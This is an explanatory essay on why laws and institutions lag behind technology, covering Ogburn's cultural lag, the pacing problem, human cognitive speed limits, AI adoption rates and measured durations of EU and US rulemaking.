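# Why institutions and laws change slowly, and whether visible harm speeds them up

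## What does it mean for laws and institutions to lag behind technology?

Regulatory lag is the time from when a technology, or a harm it causes, appears to when a rule on it takes effect. It is one case of a wider pattern in which tools tend to change first and the laws, agencies and habits around them change later, sometimes decades later. Sociologists call this pattern cultural lag, and legal scholars who write about new technology call it the pacing problem.

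People who agree that laws and institutions lag behind technology disagree about why. Some think institutions can change only as fast as people can notice, argue and learn, so no reform will ever push them past a certain speed. Others think governments can act within days or weeks once a harm is plain to see, and that most of the apparent slowness is officials waiting for proof. The first view leaves two remedies, slowing the technology or writing rules before they are needed. If the second view is right, spending money on measuring harm should make laws change faster.

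### Tools and ways of organising people

In 2001 the economists Richard Nelson and Bhaven Sampat proposed treating ways of organising people as a kind of technology. Nelson illustrates the idea in *What Makes an Economy Productive and Progressive?* with the example of baking a cake. The recipe, with its ingredients and steps, is the physical technology. The way several people divide and coordinate the baking, which the recipe doesn't cover, is the social technology.

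The rule that drivers keep to one side of the road is a social technology. So is money, which works because each seller expects the next one to accept it, and so are Wikipedia's editing norms, such as assuming good faith in other editors. In *Physical and Social Technologies, and Their Evolution*, Nelson also counts business forms, public policies and regulatory structures as social technologies, and reserves the word "institution" for those whose use is general and expected. He argues that societies find social technologies harder to improve than physical ones. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* extends the term to the institutions through which people pool information and reach decisions.

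Laws and institutions may change more slowly than technology because they depend on many people changing together. A firm can install a new machine on its own, but a new traffic rule does more harm than good until nearly every driver has learned it and trusts the others to follow it.

### Ogburn's half-century

The American sociologist William F. Ogburn gave the classic account of this lag in 1922. He distinguished material culture (tools, machines, buildings and raw materials) from adaptive culture (the customs, laws and governments through which people adjust to material conditions). He hypothesized that material culture usually changes first and adaptive culture follows later, and that people suffer in the interval because they are living under rules made for older conditions. He allowed that rules could in principle change first, but only in a society with a very high degree of planning,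 prediction and control.

Ogburn's main test case was industrial accidents. Accidents were few in a handicraft economy, and the common law of negligence was adequate because the injured person could sue whoever was at fault. Machine industry made accidents common, and during the same period the courts made it harder to sue over them. From 1837 in England and 1841 in the United States, employers could escape liability by arguing that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been careless, or had been injured by a fellow worker. Workmen's compensation laws later replaced the lawsuit with a nearly automatic payment and put part of the cost on industry.

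To measure the lag, Ogburn had to date both the need for compensation laws and their adoption. No American state had such a law in force before 1910, but five had one at the start of 1912, 22 by 1915 and 40 by 1920, and he chose 1915 as the date of adoption. The need was harder to date because nobody had counted accidents in the first factories. Ogburn took the 3.5 million men and boys in industrial occupations in the 1870 census and applied a death rate of about one per thousand, which he had worked out from 1913 figures. He estimated 3,500 deaths in 1870 alone, and some 100,000 injuries that kept people from work for four weeks or more. He concluded that the country had needed compensation laws by some point between 1850 and 1870, so the lag was about half a century. At the same rates, some 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910.

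The later date is well established, but the earlier one depends on Ogburn's judgement. He applied a twentieth-century accident rate to a period four decades earlier and decided for himself how many deaths made a law overdue. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the hypothesis and its reception, critics attacked the concept as subjective, yet many intellectuals kept using it because it let them take sides on social questions while appearing only to measure. Anyone who puts a number on regulatory lag has the same problem, because they must choose when the lag began.

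One part of Ogburn's case survives the objection. Germany and Austria passed compensation laws in the 1880s, and Britain, France and Italy in the 1890s, so American legislators had working examples for about a quarter of a century before they acted. Ogburn gave several explanations for delays of this kind. Most state legislatures met only every two years, and voters had to get used to a reform before they would approve it. Above all, the whole society had to pass a law that only one class of workers needed. Ogburn thought that a population made up entirely of such workers would have acted much sooner. The courts added to the delay by striking down early acts in Maryland, Montana and New York. Of these causes, only the time people take to get used to an idea looks like a limit of the human mind.

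### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Ogburn's lag could in principle stay the same length for ever. The pacing problem is a more alarming idea, that the gap widens because technology speeds up and law does not. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, in *The Pacing Problem the Collingridge Dilemma Technological Determinism* (2018), credits the best statement of it to a 2009 book by Larry Downes, "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". The comparison is loose, since growth in computing power and growth in law have no common unit, but it has force as a warning. Suppose a rule takes five years to arrive. A technology that doubles by some measure every ten years will have grown by about 40 per cent in that time, while one that doubles every year will have grown 32-fold.

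In its current form, the worry is about artificial intelligence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compared legislatures to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Amodei wrote that in four years AI models had gone from hardly producing one sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI firms, while Congress can take several years to act on anything. He thought there was good reason for the slowness, since governments hold grave powers and usually should not use them in haste. The comparison is also less gloomy than it first seems, because in Tolkien's book the tree-people march on the third day of their council.

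Gabriel Alfour, co-founder of the AI safety start-up Conjecture, said in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (2025) that existing institutions assume a feedback loop of years, or of several election cycles, which he called "much too slow". He and the host, Spencer Greenberg, agreed that nobody writes a good regulation at the first attempt, and that people immediately look for loopholes, which somebody then has to patch. Alfour also remarked that Western countries run on constitutions some 250 years old and invited listeners to imagine using tools of the same age. When Greenberg asked what stops people from building better institutions now, Alfour pointed to a lack of the ambition that political reformers had in the late eighteenth century, and ruled out intelligence and science as the obstacle.

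Changing laws faster is not obviously the answer, because of a trade-off known as the Collingridge dilemma. As Liu (2026) summarises it in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper on AI-driven robots, a technology is easiest to shape before anyone fully knows its consequences. By the time the consequences are visible, people and firms depend on the technology and it is hard to control. A legislature that acts early may therefore write the wrong rule, but if it waits until the right rule is clear, it may be unable to enforce it.

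Amodei's account roughly fits both halves of the dilemma. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, but did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. He argues that a law written then could easily have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. The company supported transparency laws as a stopgap because they would at least produce information. By mid-2026, after its Mythos model had exposed serious risks to cybersecurity, Amodei considered the dangers definite enough for binding rules. He also feared that the first government actions were at least a year behind the technology.

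### Where the time goes

Regulatory lag has three parts. Recognition lag is the time before people with the power to act notice the problem. Decision lag runs from then until they adopt a rule, and implementation lag runs from adoption until the rule works in practice.

A stock-market rule from 2010 illustrates the division with unusually exact dates. High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, became possible around 1998 and grew quickly from 2005. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, in what traders call the flash crash. The exchanges already had a rule for halting trading, but it applied only if the Dow Jones index fell 10 per cent, and the index was down 9.16 per cent at its lowest. On 10 June the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal market regulator, published new rules that required exchanges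 to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. The rules ran as a pilot until 10 December and covered only the shares in two large indexes and some related products.

Recognition took about five years, counting from 2005. The decision took five weeks, and implementation began with a six-month trial. Whether the regulator looks slow or fast therefore depends on which stage is measured. The rule was also modest. In 2012 the regulator was still several years away from having the full record of orders it needed to reconstruct such events properly.

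The delay in the compensation laws divides differently, because states took at least as long to decide on a remedy as to recognize the problem. At least one legislature had noticed the problem by 1885, when Alabama changed the old liability law by statute. States did not begin to adopt compensation in earnest for another 25 years. Putting it into effect across the country took most of the following decade, and even then the typical state law covered perhaps three-quarters of employees at most.

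Officials can be slow to recognise a change even when they are looking for it. Liu gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over the carrying while people go on picking and packing. Employment statistics show whether people have jobs, but not how those jobs have changed, so the figures look healthy while the work is being reorganised. Liu also gives a useful rule for deciding when the lag ends. A response counts when it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, or starts providing money or other material help. Speeches and preliminary consultations do not count, since otherwise a government could shorten its measured lag just by making an announcement.

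Lag is the wait for a restriction on something people can already do, while regulatory delay is the wait for permission to do something that already works. Software has mostly been subject to lag, because developers may release it without approval. Medicines need approval first, and Amodei says they usually take seven to eight years to get through the American and European drug regulators. He worries about lag for AI itself and about delay for the medicines that AI may help discover. The two problems need different solutions, but people who complain that government is slow often don't distinguish between them.

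### Two claims about speed

The hard-cap claim is that institutions cannot change faster than some fixed rate, because people must understand, agree to and comply with each change. *The future and its friends* points out that Congress is the people who work in the Capitol and their shared rules and habits, much more than the building. Changing an institution therefore means changing what many people know, expect and do. Ogburn mentions a subway whose managers tried to save time by asking passengers to board by the end doors and leave by the centre ones. The managers gave up, partly because so many passengers would have had to change a habit.

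The strongest version of the claim is that institutions need a minimum amount of time to adapt, however urgent the problem. A parliament can pass an act overnight, but the act changes little until officials, firms and judges have understood it and changed their conduct, and some of that work has to happen in sequence. Technology has no comparable minimum, so on this view, the faster it moves, the further behind institutions fall.

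If human thinking and learning limited how fast societies can adapt, the record would show a minimum time that no country beats, even in an emergency. Most of that time would also have to be spent thinking and learning. Months spent waiting for a legislative session to open, or for an opponent to give way, are not evidence of a mental limit. Britain regulated aviation in 1920 and the Soviet Union in 1921, while the United States, where the Wright brothers first flew in 1903, had no federal law until May 1926. American legislators had the same kind of brain as British ones, so something else must have held them back. But the minimum could still be shorter than the time Britain took. The claim would be refuted if a whole society changed its conduct within weeks, or if the minimum kept falling over a long run of cases as communication improved. Its supporters also need to say how long the minimum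 is, because a limit without a number is compatible with any record.

The visibility reply is that policy can move quickly once people can observe the change or the harm. In its strongest version, recognition, the first of the three parts of the lag, takes most of the time, and the later steps take only weeks when nobody can doubt the problem. The trading rule of 2010 fits this version well. Some people also draw a lesson about timing. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) heads a discussion between the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo with the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." On that reasoning, a restriction that comes before people understand what's at stake wastes the opportunity.

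To show that laws change quickly once harm is visible, one would measure the time from when each harm became visible to when a law followed. The interval should be short in most cases, and the cases must include disasters now forgotten because no law followed, since famous reforms alone would prove nothing. The laws would also need to have some effect, and laws addressing similar but less visible harms should have taken longer to pass.

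A harm in plain view that went without an adequate law for years would be evidence against the reply, and Ogburn's accidents are a fair candidate. Families, employers and courts all knew that factories and railways killed people. In the first decade of the twentieth century, New York already had an employers' liability law, but insurers there paid out on only about one reported injury in eight. A defender of the reply can say that the deaths came one at a time and nobody saw the total because nobody was counting. That may well be right, but the reply could become true by definition if every slow case is explained by saying the harm wasn't visible enough. A fair test needs a standard of visibility set in advance, such as a verified count of injuries. For AI, Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, argue for a standardised and independently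 verified system to track harms.

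## Do human minds set a maximum speed for institutions?

Computers keep getting faster, while nobody has found a way to make people think, talk or learn much faster than they did a century ago. Few people dispute this, but supporters of the hard-cap claim also have to show that the fixed speed of thought is what holds institutions back, and that the resulting limit is low enough to matter. A minimum of ten years of human thought per law would be alarming, but a minimum of ten days would rarely slow legislatures down.

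### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say they expect AI that can do the work of human researchers to bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while they estimate that the number of AI systems that could run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because the available hardware multiplies by 2.5 and its efficiency by ten. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort grows at close to the AI rate.

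To illustrate such a decade, they imagine the century after 1925 running ten times faster. About 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

If everything sped up equally, the people in this story would also think ten times faster and notice nothing odd. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up and people don't. They isolate it with a second thought experiment, in which the century runs at its normal pace, with all its inventions, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. That is a tenth of an ordinary waking day, so people would have ten years' worth of waking hours to deal with a hundred years of change.

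The thought experiments vividly show what would follow from a fixed human speed, but they are weaker evidence for a minimum time than they first appear. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". He assumed that the government would still have reached a decision. His testimony supports the view that a government can nearly always act sooner if it accepts a higher chance of a bad mistake. On that reading, the maximum speed is the point at which further haste would do more harm than further delay. That point depends on the stakes, so a government can set a parking rule quickly because it can correct the rule later.

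MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that both human brains and the rigid schedules of political institutions slow change, whereas the hard-cap claim involves only brains. Legislators can change a schedule, as they do when they recall a parliament from its holidays, so only brains could set a limit that no reform would remove.

### Steering with old information

In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), Sandberg describes the mismatch in terms of control engineering. If a boat responds late to the wheel, the helmsman turns too far one way and then too far the other, because each correction is based on where the boat was earlier. Quicker reactions make the steering stable. If the boat speeds up and the helmsman doesn't, the steering becomes unstable again, and control can fail suddenly after working well for a long time.

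Sandberg calls a difference in speed between a process and whoever controls it a "cybernetic gap". A trading firm has one if it can't halt its own software in time. An "ethical gap" is a difference in speed between computers and the human world, which leaves people too little time to settle what the computers should be used for. A country has this problem if lenders use software to decide who gets loans before anyone has argued about what would be fair.

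Governments are made up of both people and computers, so the speed gaps also exist inside them. Sandberg thinks officials can speed up information processing and formal, well-defined decisions, but making sense of a new situation and deliberating about it still happen at human speed. The trading halts of 2010 combine both speeds, since regulators took five weeks to write the rule and exchanges can now apply it automatically. Such a rule works only if its designers chose the right trigger. A halt triggered by falling prices doesn't respond to other kinds of trouble, and Sandberg warns that it may create a false sense of security.

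Slow central decision-making doesn't have to slow down everything beneath it. An empire loses a province if rebels can entrench themselves before news of the revolt reaches the capital and the army arrives. Empires dealt with this by letting local governors act without waiting for the capital. Sandberg sees the same design in modern societies, where fashions change quickly, policies and laws more slowly, and constitutions most slowly. The arrangement fails if the layers become disconnected. Sandberg suggests this may have contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators did not understand the new products that banks were selling.

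The closest thing to a hard limit in Sandberg's paper is the time leaders have to respond to a nuclear attack. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which leaves just enough time for the leaders to speak by telephone. Between Islamabad and Delhi it takes five minutes. No reform of either government would let its leaders consult widely in that time, so the most they can do is carry out an earlier plan. These limits are too short to explain why laws take years.

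Sandberg also points out that nobody can rationally decide faster than the relevant information arrives, however fast they think. If a chemical causes cancer ten years after exposure, a regulator with unlimited intelligence but no experimental data would still have to wait for much of the evidence. People blame slow minds for some delays that are actually caused by waiting for information.

### Ten bits per second

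In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, reviewed measurements from most of the past century and concluded that people act on information at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A player of Twenty Questions who thinks of something within a few seconds has picked one item out of roughly a million, because twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ possibilities. That is 20 bits in a few seconds, or at most 10 per second.

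The central example is typing. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second, and at five characters a word that makes ten keystrokes a second. Each keystroke carries much less information than the number of keys suggests, because English is so predictable that a reader can usually guess the next letter. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated the true content of English text at about 1 bit per character. Multiplying gives

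2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Most people are slower. Zimmer (2024), reporting on the work in the *New York Times*, mentions a Finnish study in which 168,000 volunteers averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second by the same calculation.

Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate seeing from moving, because slow fingers could have explained the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in 65 bits. A recent record-holder memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Another competitor memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards at nearly 18 bits per second, and the record for memorising strings of ones and zeros is about 5. The figure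 of 10 bits per second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits per second for simple choices in a laboratory to as much as 50 for recognising objects, with reading at 28 to 45.

The estimate counts only choices that change the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on connecting brains to computers, explains that pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told Zimmer that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble would give a vastly higher rate. But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

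The more relevant finding for institutions may be that people can follow only one train of thought at a time. The senses work in parallel, and a single eye can pass on about 1.6 billion bits per second, but even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. Zheng and Meister cannot fully explain this. One suggestion they discuss is that brains evolved to steer an animal towards food, and an animal is only ever in one place. A minister with forty urgent files must therefore deal with them one at a time or hand some to other people.

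We can infer almost nothing about how fast a law can pass from the figure of 10 bits per second alone. A legislator's yes-or-no vote conveys at most one bit, which takes a tenth of a second at that rate, and all the members can vote at once. Legislating takes much longer because members need time to understand the proposal, find out what their voters will accept and decide whether to trust the people on the other side. None of the tasks in the survey resembles that work. The engineers who made computers faster had the same kind of brain, so the brain's speed alone cannot explain why law falls behind engineering.

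A defender of the cap can reply that an institution depends on people's thinking every day, while a machine runs without further thought from its designers once it is built. This difference is real, but it is smaller for laws that software applies automatically, and it does not show how much thinking time a new law requires.

### The least time one statute could take

By a rough calculation, the US House of Representatives could read and discuss a very long statute of 100,000 words in about 43 hours, or five and a half working days. If each of the 435 members read all of it at 240 words a minute, the House would finish reading in about seven hours, because members can all read at the same time. If every member then spoke about it for five minutes, the speeches would take 2,175 minutes, or about 36 hours, because only one person can speak at a time.

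The assumed reading speed is a conservative estimate. At five characters per word and one bit per character, the statute contains about 500,000 bits. Someone reading at the rates in Zheng and Meister's table would finish it in three to five hours.

To understand the bill, members would also have to look up the older laws it amends, ask experts what its clauses would do and think about how people might evade it. If all this took ten times as long as the reading, each member would need 70 hours, and the total with speeches would be 106 hours, or less than three working weeks. Congress can take several years to act, so much of that time must go to something other than reading, thinking and talking about the bill.

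Even the 36 hours of speeches come from a choice about procedure. If twenty members spoke on behalf of the rest, the speeches would take an hour and forty minutes. Sandberg notes that some computing tasks split into parts that many processors can do at once, while others contain a chain of steps that must follow one another. The length of that chain sets the shortest possible time for the task, however many processors there are. Members can all read at the same time, but they speak one at a time, so doubling the size of the House would double the time for speeches and leave the reading time unchanged.

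The calculation overstates how much the legislature can do, because it assumes that members have nothing else to do. If the House can give 1,000 hours a year to debate and each major bill takes 36 of them, it can deal with 27 such bills a year. If new technology then doubles the number of matters that need a major law to 54 a year, 27 will be waiting at the end of the first year and 54 at the end of the second. The average matter waits longer every year, even though members read and speak as fast as before and each bill still takes about a week once its turn comes.

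Limited human attention much more plausibly caps how many changes an institution can consider in a year than sets a minimum time for any particular change. That would explain why both sides of the argument can find examples. A legislature can pass a law within days of a frightening event, but dozens of quieter problems then wait longer. A yearly cap also fits the compressed decade that Forethought describes, in which ten times as many questions arrive each year for people with the same number of waking hours.

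A legislature can raise this limit too. It can send bills to committees that work at the same time, or pass a broad law and leave the details to an agency with its own staff. Both methods let more people work in parallel, but they also require more coordination, since two agencies may issue conflicting rules. This extra work doesn't seem to set a fixed limit on how much capacity a legislature can add.

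### How quickly people change their conduct

Changing an institution also requires people to behave differently after a statute passes, and the maximum speed of that step might be much lower. If adults rarely changed their minds about moral and political questions, public opinion would change mainly as older people died and younger ones replaced them. However fast people could read, a reform that depended on a change of opinion would need a generation or more.

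The American compensation laws don't fit that explanation well. Most states adopted them within a decade, far too quickly for a new generation of voters to have replaced the old one. Either many people changed their minds, or the laws could pass without most people changing theirs. We can't tell from one episode how settled adult opinions usually are, but it shows that a reform can spread in much less than a generation.

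People can also change what they do without changing what they think. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn studied how much parents would pay for AI for their teenage children. Demand rose with the share of other teenagers who used it, and these social forces raised the amount by more than 60 per cent. Parents who received information about possible harms thought less well of unstructured AI use but still wanted it just as much for their own children. They also became more supportive of banning AI in schools. Follow-up experiments suggested that other people's choices influenced parents through social pressure, because telling parents about those choices barely changed what they believed about the quality of AI.

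These parents faced a problem that laws often exist to solve. Each would lose by holding back alone, and many would have liked a rule that held everyone back. Information about harm increased support for such a rule but did not slow adoption in the meantime. The increased support partly supports the visibility reply, though support alone does not put a rule in place.

People also imitate each other at work. In a post on how programmers discover tools, Henley draws on a 2026 study by Emerson Murphy-Hill, Jenna Butler and Alexandra Savelieva of how Microsoft introduced two AI coding agents early that year. If at least a quarter of the colleagues who reviewed a developer's code had recently used one of the tools, the odds that the developer would try it afterwards were 54 per cent higher. Managers had an even larger effect. Colleagues often share projects and deadlines, which may explain some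 of the association. But people who copy others don't have to work out the reasons themselves, so a new habit can spread faster than an understanding of it.

Trying a coding tool is much easier than giving up a moral conviction, and a developer who tries one can stop the next day. Evidence of this kind therefore applies mainly to rules that require a change of routine, and much less to reforms that require people to accept something they find wrong.

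### Know-how that is hard to test

Richard Nelson argues that social technology, or know-how about organising people, advances slowly because it is hard to test and copy. His explanation doesn't depend on human minds being slow. An engineer can build a prototype in a workshop, where failure does little harm, watch it break and change one part at a time. A legislature usually tries a new tax or school system on everyone at once. The results take years to appear, and by then so much else has changed that economists can disagree about what the reform did. Copying is also uncertain, because a country that borrows a foreign law must apply it with its own courts, officials and habits.

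Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study the social effects of AI, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that learning by trial is slower when mistakes can hurt people. AlphaZero, a computer program, could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because a lost game harms nobody. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades, since a mistake on the road can kill someone and each expansion had to wait until the previous one looked safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit to apply to learning about medicine or economic policy. They think societies will not, and should not, allow experiments on people to multiply at the speed of a computer.

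Their example from the history of electricity fits Nelson's explanation especially well. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for measured productivity. Factory owners found that replacing steam with electricity saved them little. The gains came after they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. Motors were available throughout, but firms in many industries had to learn by experiment how to organise work around them.

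Under the hard-cap claim, only faster thinking would help. But if the trouble is poor testing, as Nelson suggests, governments could learn sooner by trying a rule in a few places first, choosing in advance what to measure, and recording the result. Poor testing is clearly not the only obstacle, since Europe had tried out compensation laws long before American states adopted them. The Americans' difficulty was closer to Nelson's second point, because courts struck down some of their early copies.

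### Does AI also have to wait for people?

The hard-cap claim compares slow institutions with fast technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that technology changes little until the same slow people adapt to it. They separate the invention of a method, such as the language model, from three later stages: companies make useful products, individuals decide to use them, and firms, norms and laws change so that people can use them well. New methods may arrive very quickly, but they argue that the benefits and most of the harms come only in the later stages, which took decades for electricity and the internet. If that holds for AI, lawmakers are trying to keep up with the use of AI, which changes far more slowly than AI in the laboratory.

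Part of the delay comes from the need for safety. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer in testing but was useless in practice. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious. A set of slides by Narayanan, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, lists laws and norms among the things that limit the speed of the last stage, so slow institutions can delay the technology as well as lag behind it.

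The argument depends on how people measure adoption. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, concludes in *After the ChatGPT Moment* that people are taking up AI faster than they took up most technologies in history, and mentions that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can have access to AI without changing how they work. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users were using them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that adoption now feels faster than it is. People had years between hearing of the internet and being able to afford it, whereas a new AI feature reaches everyone at once and each person has to decide immediately whether to use it.

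When Narayanan and Kapoor first made the case, their main figures were from August 2024. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. By May 2026 the share using it had reached 62 per cent, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which collects surveys. Almost 90 per cent of users used it every week, but only a quarter of them, or about 15 per cent of the population, used it every day. Two surveys of use at work show it rising towards half of workers, while another shows a fall.

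Businesses have moved more slowly than individuals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which 18 per cent of firms, employing 32 per cent of workers, used AI in at least one part of the business. Of the firms using AI, 57 per cent used it in three functions or fewer. Use was higher among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, at 50 to 60 per cent. Senior executives in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's international figures expect adoption to spread slowly, with a net 4 per cent of firms expecting to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years. These forecasts may be badly wrong, and surveys can miss AI that is built into other software.

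These figures partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Access and occasional use have spread in a few years, while most firms have yet to reorganise much of their work around AI. Testing their argument properly would require data on hours worked, for which daily use is only a rough substitute. But some adopters have moved much faster than the average. By Amodei's account, the leading AI firms handed most of their programming to AI within four years, so people do not always need decades to adapt. Programmers at these firms had strong reasons to change, already worked on computers, and could catch many errors by running the code.

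In parts of the economy where people set the pace, the gap between AI and law may stay fairly stable, because customers, managers and legislators all learn at human speed. But competition can remove people from the process. Sandberg describes how delays in automated share trading fell from about a second at the turn of the century to milliseconds by 2010. Human traders could not keep up, so firms that wanted to compete handed the trading to machines. The exchanges did not have to wait for millions of people to change their habits.

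A technology can also do serious harm while few people use it. Being slow to adopt AI does not protect a hospital from criminals who already use it, and Anthropic's Mythos model exposed serious cybersecurity risks when most firms used no AI. Slow adoption therefore gives lawmakers much more time to deal with AI's effects on jobs or medical practice than with attacks that need only one capable user.

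## How long do laws and regulations take, and which steps use the time?

The European Union takes about 20 months on average to turn a proposal into a signed law. Important American regulations take two to eight years on average, depending on the agency and on when the researcher starts counting. Individual cases range from weeks to nearly two decades. Almost all of these counts start after officials have publicly taken up a problem and stop before anyone has to obey the new rule, so they measure decision lag and leave out most of the time that recognition and implementation take.

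### Passing a law

In the EU's ordinary procedure, the European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, must then agree on one text. According to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, the 415 laws completed this way between July 2019 and July 2024 took an average of 20 months from the Commission's proposal to the signing. The two bodies agreed on 86 per cent of the laws at first reading, after 17 months on average. The others, nearly all tied to a long-term budget that the Commission had proposed before the 2019 election, took 39 months on average.

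Laws passed under the European Parliament's urgent procedure took an average of 1.7 months. The Parliament had hardly used this procedure for years, but turned to it for Brexit, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. These laws passed quickly partly because the institutions skipped negotiation. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) counts 118 laws that the institutions completed without their usual three-way talks, up from 28 in the previous five-year term, though some of the 118 only consolidated existing law.

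Urgent laws may have delayed others. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024), laws passed at first reading took an average of 18 months in the earlier term, when urgent laws were rare. In the later term, non-urgent laws passed at first reading took 20 months. This would happen if a legislature could consider only a limited amount each year, because urgent laws would leave less time for the rest. But the pandemic also disrupted meetings, so urgent laws may explain only part of the two-month increase.

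Disagreement between governments held up the slowest laws. The Council blocked a directive on women on company boards for ten years. It also blocked the main parts of an asylum reform that the Commission proposed in 2016. The Commission tried again in 2020, and negotiators settled the package in December 2023 in a session of several days. A 2016 proposal on the coordination of social security was still unfinished in mid-2024, after governments had twice rejected negotiated deals. Some EU negotiations have lasted up to 13 years, according to AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour.

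A similar count for the United States Congress would be misleading, because a bill that has not passed by the end of a two-year Congress expires and has to be reintroduced. The count for a successful bill therefore covers about two years at most, even if people have campaigned for it for twenty. An unfinished EU proposal can carry over to the next Parliament, and the count continues from the original proposal. American statutes also leave many details to federal agencies, so much of the waiting comes after the president signs.

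### Writing a regulation

American agencies publish more than 2,000 final regulations a year, most of them minor. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted over 27,000 between January 2013 and January 2025. Only 1,177 of them, or 4 per cent, were major rules, which typically means an effect on the economy of at least $100 million a year.

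Estimates of how long these large rules take vary widely. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, examined 361 of them from 2005 to 2014 and found a median of 401 days. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, by Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for stronger regulation, gives a mean of 2.4 years, rising to 3.4 years for rules finished in 2015. Both counts start when the rule first appears in the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of planned regulations, and stop at the final rule.

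The two samples cover different years, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of average, since a few very slow rules raise a mean and barely move a median. In Cato's sample, 46 per cent of the rules took less than a year and 11 per cent took more than five. Agencies issued another 22 rules before they had appeared in the agenda, and leaving those out raises the median only to 440 days.

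Times also vary greatly between agencies. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which reset many payment rates every year, took a median of just over a year in Cato's sample, while the air office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) typically took two and a half years. In GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), 16 significant rules from several agencies took about four years on average and ranged from one year to nearly 14. GAO warned that the sample was too small to represent all rules.

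The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace safety standards, is among the slowest and best-documented rulemaking agencies. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that the 58 significant standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took an average of 93 months from first public notice to final rule, including 54 months before OSHA published a proposal. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. A GAO director told a Senate hearing that a quarter took ten years or more, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*. OSHA later spent more than 19 years on a standard for silica dust, according to Safety+Health's *Public Citizen*.

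Even these figures can understate the wait. GAO records 4.2 years for OSHA's limit on benzene, which causes leukaemia, because it starts counting in July 1983. But the Supreme Court had struck down an earlier OSHA limit in 1980, because the agency had not determined that workers faced a significant risk under the limit then in force. Workers waited seven years after that judgment for a new limit.

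### From first notice to final rule

OSHA's ergonomics standard was meant to protect workers from injuries to muscles and joints. The agency gave its first public notice in April 1992, published a proposal in November 1999 and issued the final rule in November 2000. It took 91 months to get from the notice to the proposal and another 12 to issue the final rule.

Before OSHA can propose a standard, it has to consult employers and unions, assess the risk, and show that the standard is technically and economically feasible in every industry it covers. Its staff visit workplaces to collect the evidence, but usually only where the employer agrees. If they need an industry-wide survey, designing it and getting approval from the White House budget office takes at least a year. Officials estimate that a panel of small businesses, which a 1996 law requires for many standards, adds about eight months.

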